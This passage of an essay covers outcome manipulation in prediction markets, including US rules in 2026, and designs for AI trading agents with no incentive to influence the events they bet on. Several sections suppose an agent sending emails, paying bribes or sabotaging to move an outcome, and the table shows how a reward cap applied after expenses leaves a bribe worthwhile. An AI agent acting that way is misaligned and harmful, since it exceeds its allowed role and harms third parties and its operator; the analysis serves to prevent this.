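- The contract helps people manage a real risk, as bets on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions do.
- The stakes are very low, or interference would harm nobody outside the market.

Such a policy could sacrifice useful information. The factory contract is corruption-prone because the factory's employees can influence the opening. Barring them from trading would remove much of the influence, but the firm set up the market to learn what they know. The loss is smaller for a public exchange, since few people need a forecast of whether the next pitch will be a ball.

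Barring participants from trading does not restrict trading by outsiders who might bribe them. In the baseball case, prosecutors say that gamblers placed the bets and bribed the pitchers, so a rule against players trading would not have been enough. Refusing to list the contract removes the stake for everyone on that exchange but does not prevent bets elsewhere.

### Punishing interference afterwards

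Turk and colleagues, whom Macey and Enriques cite as taking the opposite view, would let exchanges list such contracts, treat outcome manipulation as illegal in itself, and enforce the prohibition aggressively. This would preserve the forecasts that a listing ban would eliminate. It would also put the burden on the people who interfere rather than on all traders, most of whom never will.

Punishment works by raising c, and the increase needed grows with the position. A trader with 50,000 contracts earns $15,000 on average from the $5,000 action that adds 40 points. If investigators catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $150,000 to deter that trader. With 500,000 contracts, it has to exceed $1.95 million. A fine with a fixed maximum therefore won't deter traders whose positions are large enough. Not listing the contract avoids this problem because no one can then take a position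 in it.

The CFTC's order against George Santos over his bets on attending the 2026 State of the Union address gives an idea of the sums involved. He had to hand over $17,569.98, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stop trading for three years. If the first sum matched his winnings, a trader who faced the same terms would lose about as much when caught as she would gain when not caught. The money alone would deter her only if the chance of getting caught was above one half. (The trading ban and the publicity also count for something.)

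One in two is a hard standard to meet for an act like throwing a bad pitch, which happens in every game. Macey and Enriques's main argument against relying on punishment is that investigators would have to infer a motive from conduct that looks normal. This argument is weaker for conspicuous acts. It also matters less where the only victims were betting for fun, which is how Macey and Enriques see the Santos case.

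Position limits and punishment work better together than either does alone. If interference costs nothing and guarantees the result, and one offender in ten is caught, a $35,000 fine is enough to deter a trader limited to 3,500 contracts. Without the limit, no fixed fine is enough, because a trader can take a position large enough for the profit to exceed the expected fine.

### US rules in 2026

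A registered US exchange must monitor trading, keep an audit trail and enforce its own rules. It may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Macey and Enriques think this principle and the CFTC's existing powers already allow the exclusions they want. But Kalshi listed a contract on whether Santos would attend a speech, so the principle has not kept out contracts on events that one person decides.

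The CFTC can block contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2011 it banned all five categories outright without defining them. Nearly every attempt to apply that ban has led to a dispute, according to the law firm Cahill.

On June 10, 2026, the CFTC proposed to replace the ban with a review of individual contracts. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Event Contracts on Prediction Markets* describes a three-step review in which the agency considers whether a contract "involves" one of the listed activities before it weighs the public interest. According to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026), the proposal favours sports contracts on aggregate results, such as a final score or a season-long statistic, over contracts that depend on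 one person's actions or on pure chance. A bet on the winner of a baseball game would therefore fare better than a bet on one pitch. Macey and Enriques cite this as support for regulating at the listing stage, but they object to the CFTC's plan to count the risk of insider trading against a contract.

According to Holland & Knight (2026), the proposal would also require the CFTC to issue written findings in its 90-day reviews, and would treat a review as concluded if the agency did not rule against the contract. A doubtful contract could then pass review because the agency did not act in time.

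In early December, it was unclear whether the proposal was about to become final. By the time the text went to the White House for review in November, the CFTC had received more than 1,300 comments and 44 attorneys general had announced their opposition. Jarvis (2026) called it a final rule in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*. But The Block's *CFTC prediction market rules advance to White House review* (2026) quotes a filing in which CFTC staff were still considering whether to recommend that the agency "propose rules". On December 3, The Block reported that the White House had marked its review as concluded the day before, but the article doesn't mention a final rule. The June version would take effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

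On November 19 the Senate passed a bill to ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, an individual's death, war and US military operations. It is the first bill on prediction markets to clear either chamber, according to Grigera Naón's *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (2026). The bill would replace the CFTC's current discretion over such contracts with a prohibition, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). It still has to pass the House.

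The bill selects events by how terrible they are, whereas Macey and Enriques mainly emphasize how easily a trader can influence them. These criteria often select different events, since hardly any trader can start a war but almost any pitcher can deliberately throw a ball instead of a strike. A ban on war contracts makes sense if even a tiny chance of influence is too much, but it would not have addressed the case of the weather station in Paris.

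### Capping an AI agent's profit reward

The operator of an AI agent can leave the agent's position unchanged but count less of the profit or loss in its reward. Suppose an agent holds 100,000 "yes" contracts that it bought for 50 cents each. It will make or lose $50,000. If its reward counts only the first $1,000 of that profit or loss, its stake falls from $100,000 to $2,000.

The effect of the cap depends on whether the operator caps the trading profit and then deducts the agent's expenses in full, or deducts the expenses first and caps what is left. The table shows the expected gain in reward from four actions. Its last column is for a forecaster who has reported 70%, earns $100 per Brier point and pays its own expenses.

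| Action | Uncapped profit | Cap, then deduct expenses | Deduct expenses, then cap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 email that adds 5 points | $4,999 | $99 | $100 | $1 |
| $300 of overtime that adds 20 points | $19,700 | $100 | $400 | −$292 |
| $5,000 action that adds 40 points | $35,000 | −$4,200 | $800 | −$4,984 |
| $10,000 bribe that adds 5 points | −$5,000 | −$9,900 | $100 | −$9,998 |

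A cap applied before expenses are deducted makes the $5,000 action unattractive, but the email and the overtime are still worthwhile. Any action that costs less than $2,000 × d remains worthwhile for the trader, where d is the probability the action adds.

For some actions, deducting expenses before applying the cap is worse than having no cap. If the cap is $1,000, an agent that wins $50,000 after spending $10,000 on a bribe still has a profit far above the cap, so the bribe doesn't reduce its reward. The agent therefore has a reason to pay a bribe that would lose money on average. Fines can likewise leave the reward unchanged. An operator who caps the reward to make the agent less aggressive could easily make this mistake, because a trading account normally shows profit after expenses.

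Either cap also removes the agent's incentive to limit its position size. At 50 cents each, contracts beyond the first 2,000 don't change the agent's reward whether it wins or loses, but the operator still bears the full loss. And if the cap applies to each contract separately, the agent can regain a large stake by buying many linked contracts.

### A logarithmic profit reward

A reward equal to the logarithm of the account's value discourages large bets without a fixed cap. The agent's stake then depends on the fraction of the account it spends. At 50 cents a contract, spending 20% of the account gives a stake of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, whether the account holds $10,000 or $10 million. Spending 90% gives a stake of about 2.9, and the stake grows without limit as the fraction approaches 100%.

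Rewarding an agent for the logarithm of its wealth protects against recklessness more than against interference. For example, suppose an agent has spent 20% of its account on "yes" and can raise the chance of that outcome from 60% to 95% by spending $2,000. With a $10,000 account, acting lowers the expected logarithm of its wealth by about 0.05. With a $100,000 account, acting raises it by about 0.12, because the position is ten times as large and the action costs the same. An uncapped profit reward would favor the same choice as the logarithmic reward at each account size. The logarithmic reward may lead the agent to bet a smaller share of its money, but if the account keeps growing, the action will eventually become worthwhile again.

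### Paying by score and separating the forecaster from the trader

Paying the agent by Brier score shrinks its stake much further (last column of the table). A firm could hold a million contracts based on the agent's forecast while the agent's own stake stayed at $40. Scoring rules that never reward harm could also remove the agent's reason for sabotage, if the firm can say which outcome it prefers.

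Training a model to predict more accurately may lower its trading profits. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) in which such training made a model's trading worse, even though a fixed rule placed the trades. The agent with the best accuracy lost 14.8%. An error of a given size affects a Brier score equally at any market price, but a trader makes money only where its forecast is better than the price.

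If the forecaster also decides how much to buy and knows that its operator wants profit, it may pursue profit as well as a good score. A better arrangement gives the forecaster search tools and a score, and gives a separate program the trading account. Neither has email or a budget, so the program that can see the position has no means of acting on the event.

Raven-Agent comes close to this arrangement, with a replaceable forecasting model and fixed code that places the bets. Wang and colleagues wanted limits that would hold even when the model was confidently wrong, and they argue that enforcing them in code outside the prompt also leaves a record of why an order was rejected. The forecast is still the weak point, because the code buys more contracts when the model reports a higher probability, even if the model raised that probability by influencing the event.

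The size of the bet needs a limit that does not depend on the forecast. A flat cap of 3,500 contracts applies whether the model's forecast is 60% or 99%. It has the same weaknesses as a position limit for people, except that an operator can count all of its own agents' accounts and linked contracts, while an exchange usually cannot do the same for a trader.

### Banning contracts the agent can affect

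An operator could also apply Macey and Enriques's idea to its own agents and forbid them to trade on events they can influence. Raven-Agent's code already rejects any contract that is not on an approved list. The list could depend on the agent's tools: an agent that can only search the web might trade on almost anything, while one with access to the factory's email would be barred from contracts on the factory.

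This removes the incentive at any position size, even when influencing the event is free, which no cap on the reward can do. It also still works if the agent plans better than its developers expected. But someone has to predict what the agent can affect, which gets harder as its tools become more general. An agent with an email account and a budget could influence thousands of small events, most of which its operator would never think of.

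If an operator checks the list only when the agent buys, the agent could buy 10,000 factory contracts on Monday and receive access to the factory's email on Tuesday. The operator would also need to check the list whenever it gives the agent a new tool. An agent that already works at the factory might also buy shares in a supplier, or contracts on the supplier's earnings, neither of which would mention the factory.

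### What people have tested

Most of the evidence on these limits concerns spending, prices or trading returns. The exception is settlement on an average price, which makes a late attempt to move the price less effective. The suspicious Bitcoin trading largely disappeared after Polymarket adopted this method.

| Limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Position limits | Long use at small exchanges, and a simulation of price distortion |
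| Refusing corruption-prone contracts | Legal argument and the analogy with insurance |
| Punishment afterwards | Individual cases, with no measure of how many people it deterred |
| Capped profit reward | Part of Janus-Q's training reward, as a way to train a trader |
| Logarithmic profit reward | Theory only, as a limit on outcome influence |
| Payment by score | Many trained forecasters, nearly all without tools that affect events |
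| Bet sizes set by code | Spending caps held in Prediction Arena, and Raven-Agent's replay measured returns |
| Separate forecaster and trader | Built in Raven-Agent, but with a forecaster that could not influence events |
| Ban on contracts the agent can affect | Argument only |

Researchers could easily test the difference between the two ways of capping a reward. They could give agents a simulated trading account and a choice of actions like those in the table, deduct expenses before the cap for half the agents and after it for the rest, and count how many in each group pay the $10,000 bribe.
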